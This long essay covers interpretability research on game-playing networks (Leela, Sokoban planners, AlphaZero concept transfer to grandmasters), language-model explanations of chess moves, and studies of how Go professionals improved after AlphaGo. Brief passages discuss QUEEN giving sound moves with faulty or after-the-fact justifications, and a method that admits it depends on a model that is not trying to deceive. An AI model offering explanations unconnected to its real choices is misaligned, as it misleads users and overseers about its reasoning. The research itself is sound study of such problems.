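A human player can calculate a sacrifice, see that it works, and still play something safe. We would say that she considered the sacrifice but didn't intend it. The same distinction applies to Leela's network. In "forgotten" puzzles, the winning line appears in a middle layer, but the network plays a different move. A researcher who called that line the network's intention would predict the wrong move in every one of these puzzles.

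The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. An opponent who sees the network play a quiet move when it had checkmate in two might wrongly conclude that it had missed the checkmate and can't find others like it. She might then take an unwise risk in the next position.

A line of future moves found inside a network therefore counts as intended only if it also determines what the network does, and in the forgotten puzzles it doesn't. Even in the solved puzzles, the network meets only part of Bratman's requirement. The later moves shape the present one, but the network keeps no record of them, so they can't constrain its next choice.

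### Planning, or rules that resemble it?

A sceptic can accept all these experiments and still deny that the network plans. Training rewarded it for choosing good first moves, so it may have learned many rules such as "sacrifice on g6 if a rook can then check on h4". A network that followed this rule would store important information at h4, and a probe could often read the next move from that information. Cruz concedes that his results can't distinguish real planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

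The best evidence in chess against this reading is that parts of the network are general. The heads that follow a rook's moves do so anywhere on the board, and the head in layer 12 handles early and late parts of a line similarly. A collection of separate rules for particular patterns wouldn't need such general parts, though a sceptic could reply that a collection of broad rules might.

The evidence doesn't support the idea that a network looks one move further ahead in each layer. Litman raised the rating that Maia-3 was imitating and measured how far the calculation moved into deeper layers. If deeper layers meant looking further ahead, the calculation should have moved more for checkmates in three than for checkmates in one. Measured relative to the best other move in each position, it moved 0.154 of a layer for checkmates in one, 0.098 for checkmates in two and 0.115 for checkmates in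 three. These differences were within the margin of error.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

Clearer evidence of planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes through a small maze onto marked squares. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable. No opponent interferes with the player's plan.

In 2019, DeepMind researchers introduced a type of network for such games that has no search and no built-in model of how the boxes move. Unlike the adapted Leela network, it carries some of its activations from one step to the next, so it could keep a plan.

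In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for planning. The network must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. For each square, their probes could predict whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together these predictions formed routes from the boxes to the marked squares. The routes grew from both ends, and the network often changed a route that turned out to be blocked. The evidence for evaluation comes mainly from examples of this kind, so it is weaker than the evidence for the other two conditions.

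To test the third condition, the team built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then altered the network's activations so that the probes showed the long route instead. When the routes were for the player's own movement, the network took the long one and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. When the routes were for a box, it did so in 56% to 81% of cases. Random alterations worked about a third of the time at best.

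When Bush and colleagues gave the network more time by making it stand still for five steps, the planned routes they read from it also came closer to what it eventually did. Fixed rules that react only to the board wouldn't have improved this way, because the board hadn't changed.

#### Pacing up and down

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network of the same type often gains extra time at the start of a level by walking in a circle before it pushes a box. Its plan changes 60% faster during these walks than at other times. When the researchers trained it with a small bonus for standing still, it stood still for more of these extra steps, but the total number of them stayed the same. This suggests that it used the steps to calculate rather than to get anywhere.

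The researchers could predict which way the network would push boxes up to 50 steps ahead, with over 90% accuracy. They also altered its plan and then stopped interfering. If the altered plan was poor, the network usually formed a better one and followed it. When two plans were equally good, the researchers could lock the network into either. Bratman's planner likewise sticks to one of several equally attractive options, but can still drop a plan that turns out badly.

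The network may not choose between complete plans the way a chess engine's search does. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for signs that it gives each competing plan a value and found none. They have low confidence in this result because the network might compare plans in a way they didn't test.

#### How the network builds and keeps a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism. The network stores its plan in sets of activations. Each set covers the whole board and mostly stands for one direction, so a high number at a square in a "right" set means that a box there will go right. Other parts of the network extend a route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a marked square. When the route meets an obstacle, a negative number spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, so another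 route can take over. If two routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker, which resembles Bratman's requirement that a person's intentions fit together.

Some of these sets hold plans for later. If two boxes will pass through the same square in different directions, the network can store the second direction well in advance and activate it once the first box has gone.

The network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares. Guided by this account of the mechanism, the researchers strengthened the parts that extend routes, which enabled the network to solve a 40 by 40 level. This would be hard to explain if the network had only memorised patterns.

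They also tested whether the network relied on the plan carried over from earlier steps. They erased the carried-over activations in the 59 sets that store routes, but let the network recalculate them from the current board. The solve rate fell by 57.6%. When they did the same to the other 37 sets, it fell by only 10.5%. The network played much worse when it had to plan from scratch at every step, as a chess engine does.

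The Sokoban results show that training can produce a network that plans without anyone programming it to, which undermines the general claim that training can produce only rules that resemble planning. They don't settle the question for Leela, which has a different design and faces an opponent. The Sokoban network is also a better example of intention than either part of a chess engine, because it keeps its plan from one step to the next and depends on that plan to choose its later moves.

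## Can a machine's ideas be explained and taught to people?

A human player can't use a network's plan until someone teaches her the idea behind it, which is hard when the idea has no name. The probes in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* could detect only concepts that people had already defined, such as king safety, so they couldn't find ideas that people didn't already have.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for ideas of this kind and then tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Their longer 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, contains many of the details.

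### Finding an idea without a name

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps someone solve a task. They assume that AlphaZero's network represents each concept as a direction in its activations, called a concept vector. They wanted concepts that explain a whole plan, so they took their examples from AlphaZero's search, which selects one line of play and rejects others. If a concept led AlphaZero to choose a line, it should be more strongly present along that line than along a rejected one.

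They used only rejected lines that the search had rated clearly worse or explored clearly less, since a choice between two equally good lines may be arbitrary. They then looked for the simplest vector $v$ that fits:

$$\min \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ \ge\ v \cdot z_{t,j}^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T,\ j \le \tilde{T}$$

$z_t^{+}$ is the list of activations in one layer after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_{t,j}^{-}$ is the same list for a rejected line that branches off at move $j$. The lines are $T$ moves long, where $T$ is 5 or 10, and $\tilde{T}$ is the latest branching point. The product $v \cdot z$ measures how strongly the concept is present. The quantity to minimise, $\lVert v \rVert_1$, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $v$, and keeping it small pushes most entries to zero.

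Suppose a layer has three activations, (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (3, 1, 1) on the rejected one. The vector (0, 1, 0) satisfies the constraint because 5 is greater than 1, but (1, 0, 0) fails because 2 is less than 3. Each further pair of lines rules out more vectors. A vector of zeros would satisfy every constraint as written, so a working version needs a further condition, such as a minimum gap between the two sides. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

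This is a convex optimisation problem. Any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall, so standard software can find the best vector.

Schut and colleagues first tried the method on ideas people already know. For a set of puzzles sorted by strategic theme, the constraints held in 92% of new cases. When they pushed the network's activations along a theme's vector, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This is evidence that the network uses these vectors to choose moves, which a probe alone can't show.

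To find unfamiliar ideas, researchers collected 3,974 positions from AlphaZero's games in which the final version and a version rated 75 points lower preferred different moves. These differences came from what AlphaZero learned late in training, when it already played extremely well.

### Two filters

Many of the resulting vectors described a single position or something every player knows. The first filter kept a concept only if a second network could learn it from examples. For each concept, the team did the following:

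1. They found positions in which the concept's constraints hold, which they call prototypes.
2. As a student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's preferred move in fewer than 20% of the prototypes.
3. They trained the student to match the final version's policy on some of the prototypes.
4. They tested it on the rest.

The researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, to separate learning the concept from general improvement at chess. In the published examples, students trained on prototypes improved much more. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes brought a student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play to reach. Filtering out concepts that students could not learn this way removed 97.6% of the candidates.

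The second filter was for novelty. The team ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which the activations varied, $u_i^{h}$ for the human games and $u_i^{a}$ for AlphaZero's. They then tried to build each concept vector out of $k$ directions of each kind:

$$\text{novelty} = \min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 - \min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

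The first term is the error when the researchers build the concept from human games, and the second is the error when they use AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every $k$ they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 20 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters.

The novelty score compares games, so it measures differences in knowledge only indirectly. A grandmaster may know an idea but rarely use it because it seems too risky. Schut and colleagues chose a numerical score partly because judging novelty from a description is subjective. Any description of a new idea has to use existing words, which makes the idea sound old.

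### Four grandmasters

The preprint thanks the four participants by name: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They worked at home, in three phases:

1. For two hours, they solved puzzles drawn from three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They gave their move and wrote down their thoughts.
2. For one hour, they studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's best lines.
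3. For two hours, they solved new puzzles drawn from the same concepts.

Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasons for it. The scores are anonymous, so they can't be matched to the names:

| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | After |
|---|---|---|
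| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players solved 25% of the puzzles before and 47% after. Each player had a different set of concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight of these, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The grandmasters called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "something new", and one described a plan as useful but "not natural", but they weren't always impressed. One grandmaster, who had sacrificed a bishop where AlphaZero preferred a quiet pawn move, admitted that the sacrifice was too emotional but thought AlphaZero's plan was still within the human perspective. In another puzzle, AlphaZero was Black in a drawn position and forced an immediate draw with a pawn push. A grandmaster objected that this was the worst drawing move in practice, because Black could have played on without risk and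 waited for White to make a mistake. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to prefer a draw that is hard for the opponent to hold.

### One bishop move

In one puzzle from the first phase, the grandmaster moved White's bishop to e3, a natural square near the centre, while AlphaZero moved it to g5. If Black then attacks the bishop by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, the bishop retreats to e3. This gives the same position as the grandmaster's move, also with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

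This small difference decides a line that AlphaZero calculated:

1. Black castles, which puts the king behind the pawn.
2. White captures a knight on d4, a Black pawn recaptures, and White's queen takes that pawn.
3. Black moves another knight to g4, which opens a bishop's line of attack on the queen.
4. White ignores the attack and captures the knight with a pawn. Black's bishop takes the queen, and White's bishop recaptures.

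White has given up a queen, worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. White is better if Black's pawn is on h6, because the Black king is exposed, but is lost if the pawn is still on h7.

After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster agreed that it was clever to provoke the pawn move, which weakens one of Black's plans and gives White's pawns a target. The grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's moves in the four first-phase puzzles for this concept, but found two of four in the last phase. In one of those, White had to use a bishop to force a Black rook onto a passive square before starting play on the other side of the board.

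Schut and colleagues concede that the link between these puzzles isn't immediately clear. They describe the concept as improving one's own pieces while exploiting weaknesses and restricting the opponent, which would fit a lot of good chess.

In *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a chess blogger suspects that the grandmasters often already knew the idea. Strong players regularly provoke pawn weaknesses, but they may miss a critical move several turns later, such as the queen sacrifice, that makes the idea work in a particular position. In that case, the grandmaster needed to calculate better, which four examples can't teach.

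### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

The players probably did get better at finding AlphaZero's moves, though the numbers are small. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that standard error looks too low. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, with that average gain, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. A cruder check uses only the ten concepts whose scores changed. If each was equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would rise about 5% of the time.

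The reason they improved is much less certain. The team compared its student networks with others that trained on random positions, but it had no control group for the grandmasters. Such a group could have studied AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions and then taken the same final test. Without one, we can't tell whether the participants learned particular concepts or only learned to look for surprising quiet moves like those they had just seen. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but think it affects players of this level less because such players look for unusual moves anyway. Kramnik also had a head start because he had already studied AlphaZero's play closely as a researcher.

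The scores may also understate what the players learned. In the last phase, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one, which counted as wrong.

The lessons contained no words, so they couldn't contain a wrong explanation. But two players could take different ideas from the same four examples, and both ideas could differ from the one AlphaZero's network represents. One concept seemed to involve valuing space above material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the concept's first-phase puzzles but missed AlphaZero's move in a later one. The grandmaster rejected a pawn advance because Black's rook could then hold on to an extra pawn, whereas AlphaZero rated the rook as badly placed there.

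The team called the study an important first milestone in the preprint, but in the published version they asked readers to treat it only as a proof of concept and said that the grandmasters may have learned the concepts.

A player who understood a concept, rather than just recognising similar positions, would know when it stops working. In the bishop puzzle, she would accept the queen sacrifice with Black's pawn on h6 and reject it with the pawn on h7. She could use the idea in positions that look different, and predict how AlphaZero would continue after its first move. She could probably also explain it well enough to help a colleague improve. Schut and colleagues partly tested this by checking the players' notes, but their main measure was whether the first move matched AlphaZero's.

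### Testing an explanation in words

Press and Golubev tried the opposite approach in October 2026. They had language models explain Stockfish's choices in words, then tested the explanations on new positions, including some that were nearly identical to the originals but lacked the advantage.

One method explains a move by comparing it with a weaker one. The explanation has to name a motif, a feature that appears after the better move but not after the weaker one. A language model writes each motif as a short computer function that returns True or False for any position, so a program can check it.

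For each of 100 positions from master games, Stockfish played out several continuations after both moves. Press and Golubev sorted the resulting positions into three groups:

- Positives follow the better move, and the advantage is still there.
- Negatives follow the weaker move.
- Nearby negatives start like the positives, but the player with the advantage later makes a poor move and loses it.

The model saw four positives and four negatives. The test then used eight new positions from each group. If $a$ is the share of correct answers in a group, the generalisation score is:

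$$\text{score} = \min(a_{\text{positive}},\ a_{\text{negative}},\ a_{\text{nearby}})$$

In one example, the motif "Black has a pawn on d6" does little to explain why the move was good. It is true of the positives and false of the other negatives, but it is also true of the nearby negative, where the advantage has disappeared.

When Press and Golubev simply asked for general chess ideas, the models mostly returned specific details. For example, one motif from Claude Fable 5, a language model made by Anthropic, checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's was on a5. Fable 5 averaged 3.1%.

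### BinProp

Their alternative, BinProp, builds a stock of motifs before it explains anything. It uses 200,000 positions from strong players' games on Lichess. In half of them the player to move is clearly ahead, and in the other half clearly behind. A language model proposes one motif at a time, for 100 rounds, and a program measures how much more often the motif $f$ is true of the winning positions $W$ than of the losing positions $L$:

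$$\Delta(f) = P(f \mid W) - P(f \mid L)$$

For being ahead in material, $\Delta$ is 61.5% minus 5.5%, or 56 percentage points. BinProp drops any motif with a $\Delta$ of one point or less. If more than 70% of the winning positions that fit a new motif also fit an existing one, BinProp keeps only the one with the higher $\Delta$. The model gets feedback on its rejected proposals and tries again.

To explain a move, BinProp picks the three motifs that best combine a high $\Delta$ with a good fit to the example positions, and a language model puts them into ordinary sentences. The motifs are often recognisable chess ideas. For example, one motif from Claude Opus 5 finds positions where the opponent's pieces are tied down defending against passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop).

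BinProp raised the average of Fable 5 from 3.1% to 29.6% and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 6.2% to 20.5%. All eight models improved in both chess and Go. In Go, Fable 5 rose from 15.9% to 31.4%.

On average, a motif from the best run correctly judged only 29.6% of the positions in its worst group. A rule that answered at random would average about 35%, because it would get roughly half of each group right and its lowest score among the three would usually be a little under half. A motif can do worse than chance because it tends to give similar boards the same answer, and the nearby negatives are designed to resemble the positives.

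#### What the masters preferred

Fifteen titled players then compared pairs of explanations from the same model, one made with BinProp and one without. For each pair, they saw two positions and chose the explanation that better showed why one position was better for White or Black. They preferred BinProp's explanation in 59.9% of 232 choices. The 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is compatible with no preference. Two players who judged the same question agreed only 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices.

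The study measured which explanation the players liked. It didn't measure whether they found better moves afterwards, as the AlphaZero study did.

#### Stockfish's reasons or reasons for the move?

Press and Golubev state that their score measures how well ideas separate good positions from bad ones, "not whether they reproduce the engine's internal reasoning". BinProp's output is not based on Stockfish's internals, so if it explains that a move is good because it restricts an enemy bishop, that may be true of the position even if nothing in Stockfish's network represents restricted bishops.

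An explanation based on an engine's internals isn't automatically more useful. Press and Golubev also tested an earlier method that uses probes to read 21 human concepts from Leela's network and has a language model write commentary about the five most relevant. With Fable 5 writing the commentary, the method scored 5.1%. In their example, the commentary points to a knight in the centre. Leela's network may well represent that knight, but the knight doesn't explain the advantage.

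A concept vector, by contrast, comes from inside the engine but without an explanation in words. Neither method yet gives players an idea that is both shown to be the engine's own and explained in words they can use.

### A tutor that models its pupil

The AlphaZero study gave every grandmaster the same kind of lesson, and they couldn't ask questions. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose turning the lesson into a conversation. Most interpretability research, which studies how AI systems reach their outputs, treats the system as an object to inspect. In agentic interpretability, the system works out what the user knows and misunderstands and adapts its explanations accordingly, which helps the user understand the system better. The user and the system would each need something like a theory of mind.

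One imagined example is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complicated positional play. It then introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, and answers her questions. At first the name would mean as little to her as the made-up word "gloobish". She would have learned something only if she could tell where the concept applies.

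Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether the user can predict the machine's verdict on a new position, for example whether the concept is present. The researchers would then compare her prediction with the machine's verdict. Where nobody can obtain that verdict, they would check whether the user gets better at the task, for instance whether her chess rating rises.

Such a test would have cleared up some of the doubts about the grandmasters. A player could look at pairs of positions, with the pawn on h6 in one and on h7 in the other, and say which the concept applies to. The test would still need a control group, and the conversation makes controlled comparisons harder because no two users would have the same lesson. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop", meaning that the pupil's answers are part of the method under test.

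A model may also be unable to explain why it behaves as it does. Kim and colleagues compare this to native speakers, who speak fluently but struggle to teach the rules they follow. They hope a user's questions could help the user and the model work out an explanation together. They accept that this method depends on a cooperative model, and that inspecting the internals may be better when a model might be trying to deceive. Their proposal contains no experiment, and AlphaZero can't hold the conversations the method relies on.

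### A chess player that gives reasons

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes QUEEN, a system close to the talking engine, though it doesn't model its user. QUEEN joins Leela's network to a small general-purpose language model. Leela's network processes the position, and connecting layers let the language model use Leela's activations as it writes. The team first trained only these layers and some new symbols for squares and pieces, using questions such as which pieces attack a given square, or what the board will look like after up to eight moves.

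They then taught QUEEN to explain moves, starting with 15,000 examples written by GPT-5.6 Sol. After that it improved through a cycle much like AlphaZero's:

1. QUEEN explains a position and names three promising moves.
2. It explains the positions that arise after each of the three.
3. Another language model combines these into a better explanation of the original position, saying why one move is best and what is wrong with the others.
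4. A program discards explanations whose lines compare badly with the old ones by Stockfish's evaluation, and QUEEN trains on the rest.

Seven rounds raised its rating on the Lichess scale from 1782 to 2697. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071 in the same tests, and the median grandmaster on Lichess has a blitz rating of 2730.

#### Did those reasons move the piece?

Bhaskar and colleagues checked whether QUEEN just takes Leela's top-ranked move and invents a justification. In 1,000 positions with at least five moves almost as good as the best, QUEEN chose a different move from Leela 53.8% of the time, so it isn't just copying. But it could still be choosing its own move first and justifying it afterwards. With so many good moves available, even a slight disturbance to Leela's ranking could change which one QUEEN chooses.

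The order of the text also matters, because a language model writes one piece at a time and later words can't affect earlier ones. In the shortened example from Bhaskar and colleagues, QUEEN names the best move first and then describes what follows from it. If it usually writes in this order, the written reasons come too late to influence the choice, although they may still describe a calculation that influenced it.

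QUEEN's errors suggest that a sound move often comes with a faulty explanation. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, its first move was sound 91.6% of the time, but the full line it gave to support the move was free of mistakes only 68.8% of the time. So in nearly 23% of the puzzles, QUEEN recommended a sound move and supported it with a faulty line. People do this too, but a grandmaster who did it that often would seem to be choosing her moves by some means other than the lines she gives.

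QUEEN's written explanations have the same weakness. Bhaskar and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol grade how accurately each model used chess ideas, on a scale from 1 to 5. QUEEN got 2.76 and Sol got 3.61. Sol was grading its own explanations as well as QUEEN's, but Bhaskar and colleagues agree that QUEEN can describe patterns that aren't on the board. QUEEN still plays far better than Sol. A player who chose moves because of imaginary patterns would lose often, so some of QUEEN's stated reasons probably have little to do with its choices.

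Much of the system's strength seems to come from Leela's activations. When the team removed Leela's network from an early version and gave the language model a written list of the pieces instead, the rating fell from 1782 to about 514.

A more direct test would change the reasons and see whether QUEEN recommends a different move. Researchers could stop QUEEN before it names a move and replace a true statement in its text with a false one, such as a claim that a certain bishop can't move. They could also change the position so that a stated reason no longer holds. If QUEEN usually kept to the same move, the reason it gave wasn't why it chose that move. The explanation might still be true of the position and help a player improve, but it wouldn't be a reliable way to predict QUEEN's next move.

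## Have players come to understand the machines or only to imitate them?

Only four grandmasters took part in the AlphaZero experiment, but professionals have been studying with engines on their own for years. Their tournament games are on record, so researchers can measure whether they play better than professionals did before. But a player could have improved either by understanding why the engine's moves work or by memorising them.

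### Seventy years of professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They had KataGo choose its own move in each position and compared the two win rates:

$$\text{decision quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the player's move})$$

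If KataGo's move gives a player a 54% chance of winning and her own move gives her 51%, her move scores 97. A move that matches KataGo's scores 100. The study covers only the first 60 moves of each game.

The quality of Go players' decisions changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong engines became public in 2017. After adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, a typical move improved by 0.6 percentage points of win rate. A player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so against an opponent who hadn't improved, this would add up to about 18 percentage points by move 60.

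The score can't distinguish understanding from copying. In 2020 a 13-year-old professional cheated with an engine in an online match, and later confessed. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, scored her games with an earlier version of the measure. Her moves lowered her win rate by an average of 1.02 points in that match, compared with 2.35 in her 51 other games. The measure picked up the engine's help, but her score would have been the same if she had found the moves herself.

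#### New moves

Shin and colleagues also looked for the first move in each game that produced a sequence not found in any earlier game in their database. After AlphaGo, this move tended to come sooner, and its quality improved. These new moves were 0.61 points worse than other moves at the same stage before AlphaGo, and only 0.09 points worse afterwards.

The paper suggests that engines encouraged players to try new ideas, which may have improved their decisions. But only one move per game counts as new, about one in 60 of those measured, and the extra improvement in that move adds less than 0.01 points to the average gain of 0.6. New moves may have led to positions that players handled better, but the analysis doesn't test this.

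#### Could players have memorised the moves?

Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They removed the moves that matched KataGo's choice, about 40% of the total. The rest had improved too.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no earlier game contained, so they thought it practically impossible to have memorised the best move. Quality had still risen.
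- They looked at how players replied when an opponent first departed from KataGo's preferred moves. These replies had also improved.
- They added 600,000 engine moves to the database, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that a move copied from an engine would be less likely to count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

They concluded that memorisation can't be the only explanation.

### A competitive player's objection

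In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player who trains with AI argues that these tests misunderstand how people memorise Go. Players learn joseki, the standard sequences for a corner, rather than whole boards. Because the corners hardly affect each other early on, the whole-board position can be new even when every corner is familiar. In one of this player's practice games, the whole-board position was new from move 7, but up to move 36 both players had made only moves they had memorised for that part of the board.

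The test with unexpected replies has the same problem. Early in a game, KataGo often rates more than ten moves almost equally, and professionals know good answers to most of them. They can therefore usually answer an opponent who plays the engine's fourth choice from what they already know. The critic estimates that a tournament game requires only five to ten real decisions before move 60.

The objection that players may have memorised their moves is strong. In Shin Jinseo's second game against KataGo, his memorised sequence lasted until move 53, so improvement between moves 21 and 50 is weak evidence against memorisation.

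The critic also claims, more boldly, that professionals haven't improved after move 60, when games are usually decided, and have mostly just copied the engine's openings. The evidence comes from an earlier study. *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from 2014 to 2020 and measured how much each move lowered the player's win rate compared with the move chosen by the engine Leela Zero. Over that period, the losses shrank in each player's first 50 moves and stayed about the same in moves 51 to 140.

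These numbers refer to each player's own moves, so a player's 50th move is about the 100th of the game. The average game in the study lasted 216 moves. The improvement therefore extended over nearly half the game, not just the first 60 moves. The 2023 paper also describes it as ending around move 60, so the critic's mistake is understandable. By move 100, groups from different corners are often fighting each other, and memorised corner sequences help much less.

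The lack of improvement later in the game is also less certain than it looks because, as the critic explains in an appendix, win rate is a poor measure of the size of a mistake. On the critic's computer, KataGo gives White a 60% chance on an empty board with a komi of 7.5 and 44% with a komi of 6.5, so a single point changes White's chance by 16 percentage points. Once one side is far ahead, the same one-point mistake barely changes the win rate. If professionals now open more accurately, more of their games may still be close at move 100, and each later mistake would then lower the win rate more than it used to. This could hide a real improvement in the second half. Measuring mistakes in points, which KataGo can do, would help.

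The figures therefore support a real improvement in the first hundred moves or so. Memorisation could account for much of it, particularly in the corners, but nobody has shown that it accounts for all of it. It is still unclear whether professionals have improved in the rest of the game.

### Did the engines cause the improvement?

The timing of professionals' improvement suggests that they did come to understand the machines. In the 2021 study, they improved very little in the year and a half after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. They began to improve clearly after October 2017, when Leela Zero became available.

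Shin and colleagues argue that the delay occurred because players at first had only AlphaGo's published moves and had to guess at the ideas behind them. Leela Zero later showed players its candidate moves, the win rate for each, and the predicted continuation of the game. The researchers call this information the engine's reasoning and conclude that people need to see it to learn.

But Leela Zero also gave players far more examples, because they could now ask for the best move in any position. This is as useful for memorising as it is for understanding. A player who sees that one move gives a 52% chance of winning and another gives 47% still has to work out why.

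Military service in South Korea provides a better test of whether engines were the cause. Men there must serve for 18 to 24 months, and the researchers assumed that professionals on a base had little access to engines. In the months after Leela Zero's release, players who weren't serving improved significantly, while those who were showed no clear improvement except in one month.

Conscripts also play at most one tournament a month and have less time to practise. But these restrictions can't easily explain why the two groups diverged only after 2017, because earlier conscripts faced them too. A larger worry is that few professionals are in the army at any one time, and a real improvement in a small group may not be statistically significant.

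Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?*, compared moves from before and after strong engines became public, using 24,973 major games by 1,241 professionals from 2015 to 2019. Before the release, the average move lost 2.47 points of win rate compared with the engine's best move. Afterwards this loss fell by 0.756 points, or about 30%. Players chose the engine's top move more often and made fewer moves that lost ten points or more.

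Professionals at every level got better, but the weaker ones gained most. Young players also improved more than older ones. This is some further evidence that engines were responsible, since younger players are probably quicker to take up new software.

This study offers little evidence about the later stages of a game. Choi and colleagues analysed 749,190 moves, exactly 30 per game, so they seem to have taken a fixed number from each. They also found that the effect was strongest early in the game. Both facts are consistent with players having learned better openings, whether they understood them or memorised them.

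### Chess computers that weren't worth copying

Players can also improve with a machine that is weaker than they are. According to INSEAD Knowledge, home chess computers went on sale in the West in the late 1970s, but a shortage of microchips kept them out of the Soviet Union. They became widely available there only about a decade later. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to estimate the computers' effect, with data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games.

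Players with access to the computers improved. Discussing this study, Choi and colleagues add that the benefit went to initially weaker players with few chances to train. The best masters could still beat the computers, so players had little reason to treat the computers' moves as a model. The computers helped because they were always available for a game, when good human partners were scarce.

Practising on computers taught players to play chess, but it had a drawback. People make characteristic mistakes that the computers didn't make, and Gaessler and Piezunka found that players who practised on computers did not learn to exploit those mistakes.

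This improvement may have come from more practice, since neither copying the machine nor understanding it can be the main explanation. Practice could also explain some of the progress in Go since 2017, because engines let professionals play and review far more games than before.

### Four centuries of openings

If professionals were copying engines wholesale, their openings should have changed completely. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, looked for such a change in 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He classified each game by its first two moves, which largely determine the kind of opening.

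He measured variety with:

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of games that begin with opening $i$. If players use two openings equally often, $D$ is 2. If they use one of them 90% of the time, $D$ is only about 1.4. The database contains 256 different pairs of first moves, but players use them so unevenly that $D$ is 11.1.

Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings changed from one period to the next. The change peaked in 2018, then fell back to its level before AlphaGo. The variety of openings rose moderately from its low in 2012. No new family of openings appeared, so AI changed openings much less than young Japanese professionals did in the 1930s, when they tried many radically new ones.

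This doesn't contradict the finding that players now leave known sequences earlier. Two moves are enough to identify a family of openings but not to show what happens later in the corners, where the critic thinks players do most of their memorising. Beheim agrees that engines have changed many standard sequences. He also found a brief peak when he looked at moves three to five.

The families may have survived because they were good. As in chess, engines that learned without human games choose many of the same openings, so players had less to change than they feared. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports a similar pattern in whole games. Over 300 years of human matches, players' moves increasingly matched the choices of an engine like AlphaGo Zero. The match rate rose steeply after 2017, which suggests copying, but it had already been rising for centuries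 before there were engines to copy. People and engines can therefore arrive at the same move independently, because it is the best one.

Players also copied without machines. Beheim describes a reply that was growing more popular in the early 1990s and won a respectable share of games. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the greatest players of the twentieth century, called it poor, and it disappeared from professional play.

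### Do professionals now play like engines?

A player might learn an engine's general approach without copying particular moves. Cerioli and colleagues looked for this in tension, their term for how strongly the unsettled parts of a Go board depend on each other. When tension is low, a player can deal with one fight at a time, but when it is high, a move in one fight may also decide whether a group on the other side of the board lives.

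They built a network for each position from the groups of stones and the empty areas whose owner KataGo couldn't predict with confidence. A link between two groups is strong if they are close together and have few liberties, and if adding random stones tends to shift KataGo's forecasts for both. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of link strengths, a number that grows when many parts are connected at once. For example, with four groups and links of strength 1, the tension is 1 if the groups form two separate pairs and 3 if each group is linked to all the others.

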